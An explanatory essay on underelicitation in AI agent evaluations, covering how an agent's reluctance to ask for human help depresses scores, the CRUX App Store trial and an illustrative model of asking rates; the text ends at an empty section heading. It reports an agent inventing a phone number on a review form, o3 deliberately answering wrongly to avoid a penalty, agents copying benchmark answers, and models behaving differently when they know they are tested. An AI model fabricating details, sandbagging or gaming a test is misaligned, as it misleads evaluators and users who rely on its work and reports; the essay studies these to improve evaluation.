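# Underelicitation in agent evaluations: when reluctance to ask for human help understates what a model can do

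## What an agent evaluation measures, and why help matters

An agent evaluation tests how far a language model can get through a task that takes many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups run these tests to find out what a model can do. The results need interpretation because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

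Suppose an agent has to move a small firm's accounts from one online bookkeeping service to another. It exports the records, converts them and corrects two entries that do not balance. When it tries to sign in to the new service, the service sends a login code to the owner's phone. The owner is at her desk and would read out the code if the agent asked. Instead of asking, the agent retries the login several times, reports that it cannot go on, and stops. The evaluator's script finds no accounts in the new service and records a failure. But the agent had done most of the bookkeeping before it stopped, so the failure is poor evidence that the model cannot migrate a set of accounts.

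The *agent* here is the language model working on the task. The *scaffold*, which many authors call a "harness", is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and standing instructions. The *target skill* is the ability the evaluator wants to measure, in this case bookkeeping. An *incidental obstacle* is something that blocks the task without being part of that skill, such as the login code. Which label applies depends on the purpose of the test. If the evaluator wanted to know whether an agent could open accounts under a false name, getting past the phone check would be a central part of the target skill.

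*Elicitation* is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model to show what it can do. *Underelicitation* is a set-up that draws out less than the model can do, so the result understates its capability. A request for the login code would have been an *appropriate request*, which is one about something the agent cannot settle itself or is not allowed to, such as spending the owner's money. A request for a password already in the agent's files would have been an *unnecessary request*, which is one the agent could have done without, given its information, tools and permissions. *Under-asking* is making too few appropriate requests, and *over-asking* is making too many unnecessary ones. An *intervention* is any human action during a run that helps, corrects or unblocks the agent, whether or not the agent asked for it, so the owner typing in the login code unprompted would count.

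Obstacles like this turn up in real tests. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) list CAPTCHAs, rate limits and fragile web page buttons among the things that stop an agent which could otherwise do the job. They argue that benchmark scores reflect accidents of the test environment as well as the target skill. In their own trial, an agent published an app on Apple's App Store. They told it that it could freely hand such steps to a person, because they feared it would otherwise avoid asking. Scores can also be too high. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes web-browsing agents that found the benchmark's own dataset in a public repository and copied the answers.

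### Three readings of one success rate

A reader can interpret a success rate as the best the model can do with reasonable support, as its average performance, or as what it does with no human involved. The bookkeeping agent's success rate of zero means something different under each interpretation.

A score of zero is too low as a measure of the best the agent can do with reasonable help. The owner could have supplied the code in ten seconds without touching the accounts, but the agent didn't ask, so the score missed an ability it had. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this best case matters for early warning, because a capability that needs favourable conditions today may soon be common. They add that when the underlying chance of success is low, one success under such conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. Reasonable help also needs a limit. Reading out a code leaves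 the bookkeeping to the agent, but if the owner found the two faulty entries, she would be doing some of it herself, and a success after that would overstate the model's ability.

Average performance is the success rate over many tasks and attempts under the conditions the evaluator chose. This rate may rightly include failures caused by the agent's reluctance to ask for help. If a company sells the same agent with the same instructions, it will get stuck at the same login page for customers, and a buyer would want to know that. But if the real product tells the agent to ask for help and the test did not, the test average doesn't measure how the product will perform.

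If no human is available, zero is the correct score. Nobody can read the phone, so an agent more willing to ask would still have failed, and it might have done worse on other tasks if it waited for a reply.

The best-known measure of agent ability is the time horizon published by METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. Agents attempt the tasks without any human input, as METR (2026) noted in a February comparison of scaffolds. A January note on the measure's limits, also from METR (2026), discusses whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could do a three-year project with the feedback a manager normally gives, or entirely alone. The note's author says there is no right answer, because none of the tasks involves a multi-turn exchange with a person.

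Which figure a safety analyst needs depends on whether the scenario that worries them includes a human who would help the agent. A criminal using an agent to break into a company's network would willingly give it login codes, so the relevant figure is the agent's best score with human help. An agent that has escaped its operators' control has no such helper unless it finds one, so its unaided score is more relevant. An evaluator who reports a score without saying whether anyone was there to help leaves readers unable to tell which scenario it applies to. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues more generally that a capability claim that omits the elicitation set-up is really a claim about a testing configuration.

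The three readings rest on a distinction between ability, what a model can do, and disposition, what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers some evidence that dispositions affect scores. In its experiments, trained predictors of whether a language model would succeed improved for most of the models when they took account of dispositions as well as capabilities. One such disposition was ultracrepidarianism, the habit of making claims about things one does not know, which resembles guessing when one could ask. The gain was small, usually 0.02 or 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, and the experiments did not test agents that could ask a person for help. The results make it plausible that reluctance to ask affects scores, but they do not show by how much.

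### How evaluators try to draw out ability

Under-asking is one of several causes of underelicitation. A weak prompt may leave unclear what counts as success. Poor tools may stop the model from carrying out a sound plan. A low limit on tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, may end the run before the work is finished. The model may also underperform deliberately, either because its developer trained it to fail the test's particular tasks or because it holds back on its own. Under-asking differs from the first three causes because the resource the model needs may be available throughout the run but go unused.

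The guidelines in METR (2024) sort failures by how easily they can be fixed. "Spurious" failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or an ethical refusal that a little extra training would remove, have an easy fix that works everywhere. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. "Tradeoffs" are failures whose fix for one set of tasks may cause problems on another. METR recommends that evaluators correct for spurious failures even in the final test, by fixing the fault and rerunning, by patching the run and letting it continue, or by counting it as a success. Real failures should count against the model if they remain after an honest attempt to improve performance on practice tasks.

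The bookkeeping case fits this scheme only in part. METR's list of task bugs, which it always counts as spurious, includes services that detect and block automated visitors, and a login code sent to a phone is a similar obstacle. The spurious failures it lists for agents include trying to ask a human for clarification when the agent has no way to do so, and waiting for approval before proceeding. METR evidently had tests without people in mind. The scheme does not list the failure of an agent that has someone to ask but does not ask, and how to classify that failure is debatable. One line in the prompt might fix it, which suggests a spurious failure, but the same line might cause needless questions on other tasks, which is what METR means by a tradeoff. The closest entry, guessing at things the model does not know and could have looked up, is listed as a tradeoff. METR described the scheme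 as informed guesses that it had not tested by experiment.

In the same period, METR tested how much elicitation can add. It ran agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as setting up a small web server or answering research questions. In the simplest scaffold, the raw GPT-4 model succeeded 5% of the time and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. This gain from OpenAI's post-training was about as large as the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, though it may be exaggerated because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight candidate actions at each step. Success rose to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. Two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so performance was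 easier to lose by accident than to improve deliberately.

These results come from models that have since been superseded, but METR's February 2026 comparison points the same way. METR compared Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, with its own general scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, which is about even, while GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%. METR found this unsurprising, partly because people mostly use such products interactively and check the work often, whereas the test left the agent alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering to do more if the user wished. This was the reverse of the bookkeeping agent's mistake, because GPT-5 acted as if it were in a conversation when there was no user.

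The UK government's AI Security Institute has made elicitation a formal part of its practice. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which it published in July 2025, describes a checklist for researchers that includes setting a proper baseline, running a pilot study, fixing egregious failures and reporting negative as well as positive results. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The techniques it names are prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of model copies that criticise one another, but it does not include a person who answers the agent's questions.

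The AI Security Institute's more recent work examines how token budgets affect scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual and let them resubmit answers. Across seven benchmarks and up to 12 models, scores on several tests kept rising well past the point where published evaluations normally stop, and newer models generally scored higher at the large budgets. According to the institute's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens on narrow cybersecurity tasks raised the best current models' estimated time horizon, measured at an 80% chance of success, from roughly 2 hours to 14. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

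The institute concludes from this that a score still rising when the test ends is a lower bound. This rule is useful, but it does not catch scores held down by missing help. An agent that needs a code from somebody's phone can use fifty million tokens at the login page without getting any further, and its score will level off just as it would if the model had reached the limit of its ability. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a plateau may come from the test's own restrictions, such as a cap on the number of turns. An agent's failure to ask a person for help can also cause a plateau, and a larger budget will not reveal that cause.

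### What depends on the estimate

Developers and governments use capability estimates to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. If the estimate is too low, they may leave out a safeguard the model needs, and the test result will seem to justify that decision.

In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concluded that further development would pose low risk if existing trends held. The dangers it studied included AI systems that speed up AI research. METR based its conclusion partly on an aggressive extrapolation of the time horizon over the next six months. It also read the model's reasoning and considered what OpenAI told it about elicitation. But the time horizon measures what a model can do without help, and a laboratory using the model for its own research would have staff nearby to answer questions. The model's ability to speed up AI research could therefore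 be higher than the score indicates.

The European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises underelicitation and matches both the means of likely misusers and the model's expected use. The examples of suitable measures include computing budgets, scaffolds and prompt engineering. This list also omits human help, although a test that matched the expected use of an office assistant would have to include a person the assistant could ask.

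## The App Store experiment

In their App Store trial, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent a team of people it could ask for help, which METR's time-horizon tests don't provide. They also told the agent that some requests would count against it. The trial was the first in a series called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry run. CRUX conducts *open-world evaluations*, in which an agent attempts one or a few long real-world tasks and people judge its performance mainly by reading its logs closely. The group described the trial in a long blog post in April 2026 and in a conference paper, which give different headline counts of what went wrong.

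### The task and the set-up

The team asked the agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks already test whether agents can write code, and the team cared more about whether the agent could get an app through a bureaucracy that the developer doesn't control. A developer has to set up the certificates that tie an app to its maker, prepare screenshots and a description, publish a privacy policy on a web page, fill in compliance questionnaires and submit the app for review. If Apple's reviewers reject it, the developer has to work out why and submit again.

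This makes it harder than in the bookkeeping example to separate the skill being tested from incidental obstacles. A large part of publishing an app is keeping track of accounts and filling in forms correctly, so an agent that mishandles a password has arguably shown a weakness in the skill being tested.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, running in OpenClaw, a personal-assistant program that works with models from different developers. The team chose OpenClaw because it is easy to configure, works well with a browser and can run for days. The agent ran on a virtual Mac isolated from the team's own machines, with administrator rights, a view of the screen and control of the mouse and keyboard. The team gave it a Gmail account, an Apple Developer account and an account on GitHub, a service for storing and publishing code. They reserved two steps for themselves, setting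 up the developer account and releasing the finished app to the public, because Apple's policy requires a human to do them.

Success meant that the app appeared on the App Store. The team also counted manual interventions, separating those no agent could have avoided from those that reflected this agent's limitations. The agent could message the team for support, and someone checked its progress once a day in case it had stalled without reporting it.

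Those daily checks limited the harm from silent stalling, whatever the prompt said about asking for help. If the agent had got stuck and kept quiet, as the bookkeeping agent did, a person would have noticed within about a day and could have stepped in. The checks offered much less protection against an agent that guessed and carried on, because its run would look from the outside like one that was going well.

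Before the real attempt, the team did two dry runs. The agent worked mainly through the command line and the browser, and when a command hung because the Mac needed permission, the agent took a screenshot and simulated a click on "Allow". The dry runs exposed many faults in the scaffold. The team ended them before Apple's submission process to avoid clogging the review queue, so it probably never rehearsed the form on which the agent later invented a phone number.

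Preparing the environment took about eight hours of human work and 50 dollars in model fees. That work does not count as an intervention because it came before the run. The intervention count therefore depends partly on how much the evaluators think to supply in advance. If they had included a contact phone number with the accounts, the agent would have had no reason to invent one.

### What the team told the agent about asking

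Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was being evaluated and would be judged on how often it required unnecessary human input. They also told it that it could freely leave some tasks to humans, such as solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. They chose this framing because they feared that an agent that asked for too little help would understate what the model could do.

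The blog post and the paper both paraphrase this delegation instruction instead of quoting it. The blog post refers to "unnecessary" inputs and the paper to "avoidable" ones, and either word leaves the agent to decide which requests qualify. The only example either gives of something the agent could delegate is a CAPTCHA, which is easy to classify because an agent that can't solve one can't continue. A form field for a fact about the team is harder to classify, because the agent can always type something into it.

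The instruction also has two opposing effects. Telling an agent that some requests won't count against it should make it more willing to ask, while telling it that others will should make it less willing. Which effect is stronger depends on how the agent would have behaved without the instruction, which the team didn't measure. The penalty might be necessary for an agent that tends to check every small decision, but an agent that tends to manage alone might need only the permission. The team said they were worried about an agent asking too little, but they also had a reason to penalize asking too much, because an agent that handed half the work to its evaluators would have shown little about whether it could publish an app.

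Telling the agent about the test was a debatable choice. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, have found that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and sometimes act differently as a result. This is usually called *evaluation awareness*. One response is to disguise the test as ordinary work.

Kapoor and colleagues rejected that option for practical and conceptual reasons. Each generation of models is better at detecting tests, and because CRUX publishes its plans and results, a future agent might find a description of its own test while working on the task. They also argue that an agent that succeeds in a capability evaluation has demonstrated the capability whether or not it knew about the test. This differs from an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend,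 because a model that knows people are watching can fake good behaviour and make the result misleading.

That argument works for the main measure, since an agent that gets an app published has shown that it can. It doesn't work for the count of interventions, because an agent that knows it loses marks for requests may ask less than it would when working for an ordinary user. Disclosure could therefore change the count without changing whether the app gets published. The argument also doesn't cover failures. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* includes a case in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would be penalised and that it should answer incorrectly on purpose. A model that knows about a test can therefore score below its ability, even when the test measures only capability.

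The team could also have given the disclosure about the test and the rules about asking separately. People who delegate work often say which steps to hand back and ask not to be bothered needlessly, without mentioning a test. Because this agent received both together, its behaviour can't show which of them mattered.

### From build to approval

The agent needed 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy on a GitHub web page, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple took ten days to approve the app, which then went live on the App Store.

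The run cost about $1,000 in model fees. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and almost all the rest went to checking whether Apple had replied. The team had set OpenClaw to wake the agent every five minutes instead of the default thirty, and each check used tokens. Partway through the wait, the agent began, unprompted, to delegate the checks to *subagents* (separate instances of the model that handle one part of the work) and to keep shorter daily memory files. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the earlier rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400.

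The app works, although its sound switch does nothing, and the agent uploaded a screenshot with visible formatting errors. Apple's reviewers still approved the app without substantive objections. This made the agent's task easier, but it meant the experiment didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection. The agent could plausibly have failed at replying to one, and the reviewers could easily have asked questions that only the app's owners could answer. A rejection might have created several more occasions when the agent should have asked for help.

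Kapoor and colleagues thought the agent had come close enough to doing the whole job that they warned Apple four weeks before publishing. They were concerned that someone who set up such a pipeline once could use it to submit thousands of spam apps. The number of human interventions matters a great deal in that scenario, because any intervention that recurs with every app limits how many apps a spammer could submit.

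### The five interventions

People stepped in five times during the run. The team attributed four of these to Apple's requirements or to faults in the test set-up, and one to the agent.

Signing in to Apple's systems accounted for two of the four. Apple deliberately blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs, including the one that approves a two-factor login, so a person had to handle it. The agent also had to ask the team to log in to the developer account. Another intervention occurred because the team had instructed the agent to seek approval before publishing, in line with Apple's policy. Even a faultless agent would have needed a human at these three points, so the lowest possible score on this task was about three interventions. Counting all five interventions as shortcomings would badly underrate the agent.

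The crash is harder to classify. At one point OpenClaw's background process stopped working and someone had to restart it. The team attributed this to infrastructure but acknowledged that the classification was a judgement call. In their favour, they report no evidence that the model caused the crash, and an agent cannot ask for help when its scaffold has stopped running. But they also wanted to test how well OpenClaw performs as a scaffold, and anyone else using it could encounter the same fault.

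Whether to count the crash depends on which claim the evaluator wants to make. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* draws a similar distinction for token limits. If a benchmark is meant to measure general skill at cyberattacks, a tight limit that cuts the agent off makes the score a poor measure of that skill. If the benchmark explicitly tests one combination of model, scaffold and budget, the score is accurate for that combination but may not carry over to other settings. By the same reasoning, the crash is noise in a measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 but a finding about Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw. If the aim is to warn about spam, leaving the crash out seems right, because a spammer could write a short script to restart the program.

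The team held the agent responsible for the remaining intervention. While waiting for Apple's decision, the agent lost access to the review status and couldn't find the credentials the team had given it earlier, so it asked for help. A team member suggested that it reuse those credentials and deal with the two-factor prompt. The agent briefly searched its memory but didn't try to sign in. Instead, it found that an access key for App Store Connect, Apple's website for managing submissions, was still in the hidden folder where it belonged. The key let it keep checking the status without signing in.

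This request was unnecessary because the agent already had what it needed. The team described the problem as poor memory management rather than a gap in capability, because the agent could still authenticate once it had found the key. That is a fair judgment of whether the model can deal with Apple's access controls, but it is too generous about whether an agent can complete the process alone. A ten-day task consists largely of keeping track of things, and this agent lost track until a team member nudged it. The nudge was small, though, since it gave the agent no new information and the agent solved the problem in a way nobody had suggested.

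Asking was also sensible, whether or not it was necessary. If the penalty had deterred the agent, it might have sat idle until the next daily check. It asked even though it knew such requests counted against it, so the instruction evidently didn't suppress requests altogether.

Kapoor and colleagues summarise these events differently in their two published accounts. In the blog post, they say that the agent made "just two errors, one of which required manual intervention". In the paper's abstract, they report a single avoidable manual intervention and don't give the total number of errors. The accounts are consistent, because only one of the two errors required intervention.

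| Event | Did a person step in? | Did the team count it as the agent's error? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor dialog | Yes | No |
| Login to the developer account | Yes | No |
| Approval before release | Yes | No |
| Restart after the crash | Yes | No |
| Mislaid credentials | Yes | Yes |
| Invented phone number | No | Yes |

Only the misplaced credentials appear in both counts. The phone number was not counted as an intervention because nobody intervened, so a reader of the abstract alone would not learn of it. The broken sound switch and the faulty screenshot appear in neither count, although a customer might well call them errors.

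### The invented phone number

Apple's review form required a phone number, and the agent made up a plausible one from the range reserved for fiction. The team doesn't list a phone number among the accounts and equipment it describes supplying, and only the team could say which number Apple should have. Asking would have been appropriate, and a one-line reply would have provided the number. Apple approved the app anyway. The daily checks didn't catch the made-up number, and the team found it only in a later round of log review.

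This is also under-asking, but it had the opposite effect from the bookkeeping example, where the agent stopped and its score was too low. Here the agent carried on and succeeded, and its record looks slightly better than it should because a proper request would have brought the total to six interventions. The number of avoidable interventions would have stayed at one, so an agent that understood the rule as the team meant it would have had nothing to lose by asking.

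It is uncertain why the agent didn't ask. In the blog post, Kapoor and colleagues say that one reason could have been that they had told it about the evaluation. In the paper, they suggest that their framing may have encouraged it to keep visible requests to a minimum, even if that meant inventing data. On the first explanation, the agent may have supposed that nobody would ever use the form, so a fictional number would do. On the second, it may have taken the form seriously but made up a number because it thought it would lose marks for asking. A third possibility, which the team doesn't discuss, is that the model picked up the habit from training on the work of programmers, who routinely fill forms with dummy data while they build and test software. In that case, the invented number might have appeared under any instruction.

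Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the agent discounted the form because it knew about the test, the evaluator could stress that real reviewers will read what it writes. If the penalty deterred the agent from asking, the evaluator could add facts about the owners to the list of things it may freely ask for. If the agent had a habit of using dummy data, the evaluator could try the obvious fix, a plain rule that forbids invented details.

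The agent asked for the credentials even though the same penalty applied, so fear of losing marks can't fully explain why it didn't ask for the phone number. It may have mattered more that the agent couldn't continue without the credentials, whereas it could enter any ten digits as the phone number and move on. An agent that asks only when it can't proceed would have done the same, and the team's example of a CAPTCHA, which also blocks progress, could have reinforced that pattern. If so, an evaluator who looks for under-asking only where runs stall will miss the cases in which the agent guessed.

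The team also regards the inconsistency as an alignment concern. An agent that sometimes asks and sometimes silently makes things up has a different alignment profile from one that always does the same thing, and its behavior on a given occasion is hard to predict. The problem isn't confined to this run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites a finding by other researchers about web agents that broke written policies on when they needed input from the user.

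In the same work, reading logs also led to an upward correction of a score. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the researchers looked at how often agents succeeded in all five attempts at a task. The logs showed that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the benchmark to underelicit this consistency by nearly 50%. The logs of the App Store run showed a fault behind a success, and they may contain other faults. Kapoor and colleagues caution that analysis of such long logs is never complete, and they have released theirs so others can search them.

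### The comparison that is missing

In the App Store run, one agent working under the delegation instruction asked for help when it was stuck and failed to ask at least once when it should have. This doesn't show that the instruction prevented underelicitation, because the team carried out only one full run, with one instruction. To show that, they would have had to give the same task to agents with a different instruction and find that those agents asked for too little help and did worse. In their account of the dry runs, they describe faults in the scaffold but no agent that failed to ask for help. They had reasons to worry about underelicitation, but they didn't test for it.

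The team's next published experiment doesn't fill this gap. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw, now with Claude Opus 4.8, the research questions of two unpublished papers. To check whether the scaffold was responsible for the results, they repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's Codex. That comparison changes the model and the scaffold together, and it wasn't designed to isolate the effect of an instruction about human help.

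A single extra App Store run with a new prompt wouldn't have settled much either. Kapoor and colleagues warn that open-world evaluations are a poor way to compare agents, because results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between two agents. The same problem applies to comparing two prompts, so an evaluator would need many runs with each. At $1,000 and ten days per run, twenty runs would cost $20,000 and add twenty trial apps to Apple's queue.

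Most of the money was spent while the agent waited for review, so a cheaper design is possible. The agent filled in the review forms during the first 45 minutes, and that phase, including submission, cost 25 dollars. To study only the requests, an evaluator could stop each run once the form was complete, before submission. The prompt could include or omit the disclosure of the test, the penalty for unnecessary requests, and the list of free requests, which makes eight versions. Twenty runs of each version would cost about 4,000 dollars, as much as four full runs. The evaluator would count both the appropriate requests the agent made and the details it invented, because an agent that made up the phone number and asked about something else could make as many requests as one that asked for the number. This test would still miss anything that comes up only during the long wait for review, as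 the mislaid credentials did.

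## How missing help lowers an estimate, and how given help can raise it

A single App Store run couldn't measure how much an agent's willingness to ask for help affects its score, but a simple mathematical model can show what the effect would depend on. The model's formulas and numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

### How reluctance to ask lowers a score

Suppose a task tests one target skill and puts k incidental obstacles in the agent's way. The agent manages the target skill with probability q. At each obstacle it asks a person for help with probability r, and an answer clears the obstacle with probability h. When it doesn't ask, it still gets past with probability w, by guessing correctly or finding another route. Its chance of clearing one obstacle is therefore r·h + (1 − r)·w. If the obstacles are independent of one another and of the target skill, the chances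 multiply, and the evaluator observes a success rate of

S = q × (r·h + (1 − r)·w)^k

Suppose an agent with q = 0.8 faces three obstacles. Answers always work (h = 1), and the agent gets past an obstacle unaided 30% of the time (w = 0.3). If it asks at one obstacle in five, it clears each with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and S is 0.8 × 0.44³, or about 0.07. If it asks at nine in ten, it clears each with probability 0.93, and S is about 0.64. An evaluator who saw only the scores would rate the agent about nine times as capable in the second case, although its ability is the same in both.

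| Obstacles (k) | Score if the agent asks at 20% of them | Score if it asks at 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.39 |

Both scores fall further below 0.8 with each added obstacle, so they fall most on long tasks if those contain more obstacles than short ones. Even the agent that nearly always asks loses about half its score over ten obstacles, because it still has a 7% chance of getting stuck at each one.

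Reluctance to ask lowers the score only when asking works better than not asking (h > w). If nobody reads the agent's messages, asking achieves nothing and h is zero. If the agent is good at working around obstacles (w = 0.95), it scores 0.71 even though it asks at only one obstacle in five. But w includes anything that gets past the obstacle, such as the invented phone number, so a high w can reflect either resourcefulness or fabrication that nobody checks.

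An evaluator who knew r, h and w could recover q by dividing S by the chance of clearing all the obstacles. This correction is very sensitive to error for the reluctant agent. If w is really 0.30, an evaluator who puts it at 0.35 gets a corrected estimate of 0.62, and one who puts it at 0.25 gets an estimate above 1, which is impossible. It is safer to measure the gap directly, by running the same task with and without the missing information, or to remove the obstacle. METR removes the obstacle when it repairs a spurious failure, which raises the chance of clearing that obstacle to 1 in the formula.

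### Obstacles that share a cause

The formula assumes independence, as did an early explanation of why agents fail at long tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that METR's time-horizon data fit a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. One rationale is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. Success then falls exponentially with length, and doubling the length squares the chance of success. Incidental obstacles that turn up at a steady rate would produce the same pattern. The reluctant agent in the example would lose more than half its remaining chance of success at every obstacle, while the other agent would take nine or ten obstacles to lose half.

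Ord noted in a footnote that tasks may differ in difficulty per minute, in which case the average over many tasks falls more slowly than an exponential. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ord dropped the constant failure rate in 2026 and concluded that agents' failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao argues that the data don't support this conclusion either, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

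Zhao cites a finding by other researchers that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs of the same task, the agent either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60% predicted under independence. Failures therefore cluster in particular tasks. An obstacle that stops the agent every time would cause this, but so would a task that is too hard for it. Zhao says researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths to learn how failure builds up within it. An experiment on asking for help could similarly add or remove obstacles while keeping the rest of the task the same.

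The score in the example is higher if requests for help are clustered by run. Suppose that in 20% of runs the agent asks at every obstacle and in the rest it never asks. The formula becomes S = q × (r·h^k + (1 − r)·w^k), which gives 0.18 for three obstacles instead of 0.07. With ten obstacles the score is 0.16 instead of almost zero, because the runs in which the agent asks still succeed at the usual rate. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which one hidden factor decides every step. If that factor is favourable a fifth of the time, two steps in a row succeed a fifth of the time, whereas multiplying the chances of each step gives one in twenty-five.

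One answer may also clear several obstacles. If the same missing password blocks three steps, k is effectively 1 and the reluctant agent scores 0.35.

Dependence between requests can also lower the score. An agent that expects penalties to add up might ask at the first obstacle and then never again. It would clear the three obstacles with probability 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 and score 0.07. An agent that also asked at a third of the obstacles, but decided independently at each one, would score 0.12. To work out how far a score is too low, an evaluator therefore needs to know how requests are spread within and between runs, as well as the average rate of asking.

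### When an agent asks

So far r has been a fixed number, but an evaluator can influence it through the delegation instruction. Suppose success is worth V to the agent, and a request that the evaluator judges unnecessary costs it a penalty C. Let u be the probability of that judgement. Asking has an expected value of (chance of success if it asks) × V − u × C, while guessing has an expected value of (chance of success if it guesses) × V. The agent does better to ask when

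(chance of success if it asks − chance of success if it guesses) × V > u × C

If an agent's chance of success is 0.95 when it asks for help and 0.70 when it guesses, and success is worth 10, asking gains 2.5 before any penalty. With a penalty of 4 and a one-in-five chance that the evaluator objects, the expected penalty is 0.8, so the agent asks. If it is sure the evaluator will object, the expected penalty is 4, so it guesses. It switches at u = 0.625, where u is the probability it assigns to an objection. The rule can roughly describe an agent that doesn't do this calculation, since training that rewards success and penalises needless questions could push it towards the same behaviour.

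The rule adapts a standard idea from decision theory, the value of information, which is how much a person can expect a decision to improve if they learn something before making it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models in *Value of Information*. Their agent estimates how likely each possible user intention is, considers the possible answers to a question, and works out how much better its final choice would be on average after hearing one. It asks only if this gain outweighs the user's time and effort. In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

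One of those alternatives was to ask whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed level. Dong and colleagues object that such a cut-off does not account for the stakes, and the illustrative numbers support this. If success is worth 1 instead of 10 and the agent's confidence stays the same, asking gains only 0.25, and the agent should guess even when the evaluator would object only one time in five.

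In that experiment, the drawback of asking was the user's effort, which every question requires. Under an instruction like the App Store team's, an agent under test is penalized only if someone judges its request unnecessary, so it has to predict the evaluator's judgement. A vague instruction can make u high even for requests that the evaluator would have welcomed.

A list of penalty-free requests removes this uncertainty because it sets u to zero for everything on the list, so any gain justifies asking. The evaluator could instead reduce the penalty for all requests (in the example, to anything below 2.5), but that would also encourage the agent to ask questions it could have answered itself. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar allowance. Its assistant asks when the expected benefit of a question, minus any penalties, exceeds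 the value of acting at once, and messages within a word limit carry no penalty.

A free list won't help if the agent thinks its guess is as good as an answer. Suppose it rates its guess at 0.90 when the true chance is 0.70. Asking then seems to gain only 0.5, which is less than the expected penalty of 0.8. Removing the penalty would still make asking worthwhile, but if the agent rates the guess at 0.95, it sees no gain and has no reason to ask even without a penalty. The invented phone number comes close to this case, whereas asking for the mislaid credentials could gain as much as 9.5, enough to justify even the full penalty. The rule therefore fits the App Store run, although it doesn't prove that the agent weighed these penalties. It also suggests that banning invented details would do more to prevent the made-up phone number than a longer free list would.

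An agent that knows exactly how to release an app may still need to ask whether it is allowed to. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes authorisation in its account of what a question is worth. Under that account, an answer can have positive value as information only if it changes the agent's beliefs, what the agent is allowed to do, or the value of its later actions. An evaluator who scored only task success would miss the value of asking for permission.

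The value of u depends on who judges which requests were unnecessary. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids human judgement by turning each task into an optimisation problem. A solver computes how much each hidden fact could change the best decision, which gives every question a value. This method only works for tasks that researchers can write down as mathematics, so it can't be used for publishing an app.

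An agent that lacks a fact can search for it instead of asking or guessing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that doesn't know whether its records contain the missing fact. Each failed search makes it less likely that they do. Suppose the records contain the fact with probability 0.6, and one search finds a recorded fact half the time. By the paper's formula, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. If the earlier searches fail, the second succeeds with probability 0.21, the third with 0.14 and the fourth with 0.08. At some point, asking becomes the better choice.

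In this model, a penalty for asking can help by making further searching worthwhile. The App Store agent found its access key soon after asking for help, so another search beforehand might have made the request unnecessary. But Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the person can answer while it carries on. An evaluator who treats every early question as a lack of effort would penalise sensible planning. These results assume that the agent knows the odds of finding the fact and that every answer is correct, and neither is certain in a real test.

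### When help does part of the work

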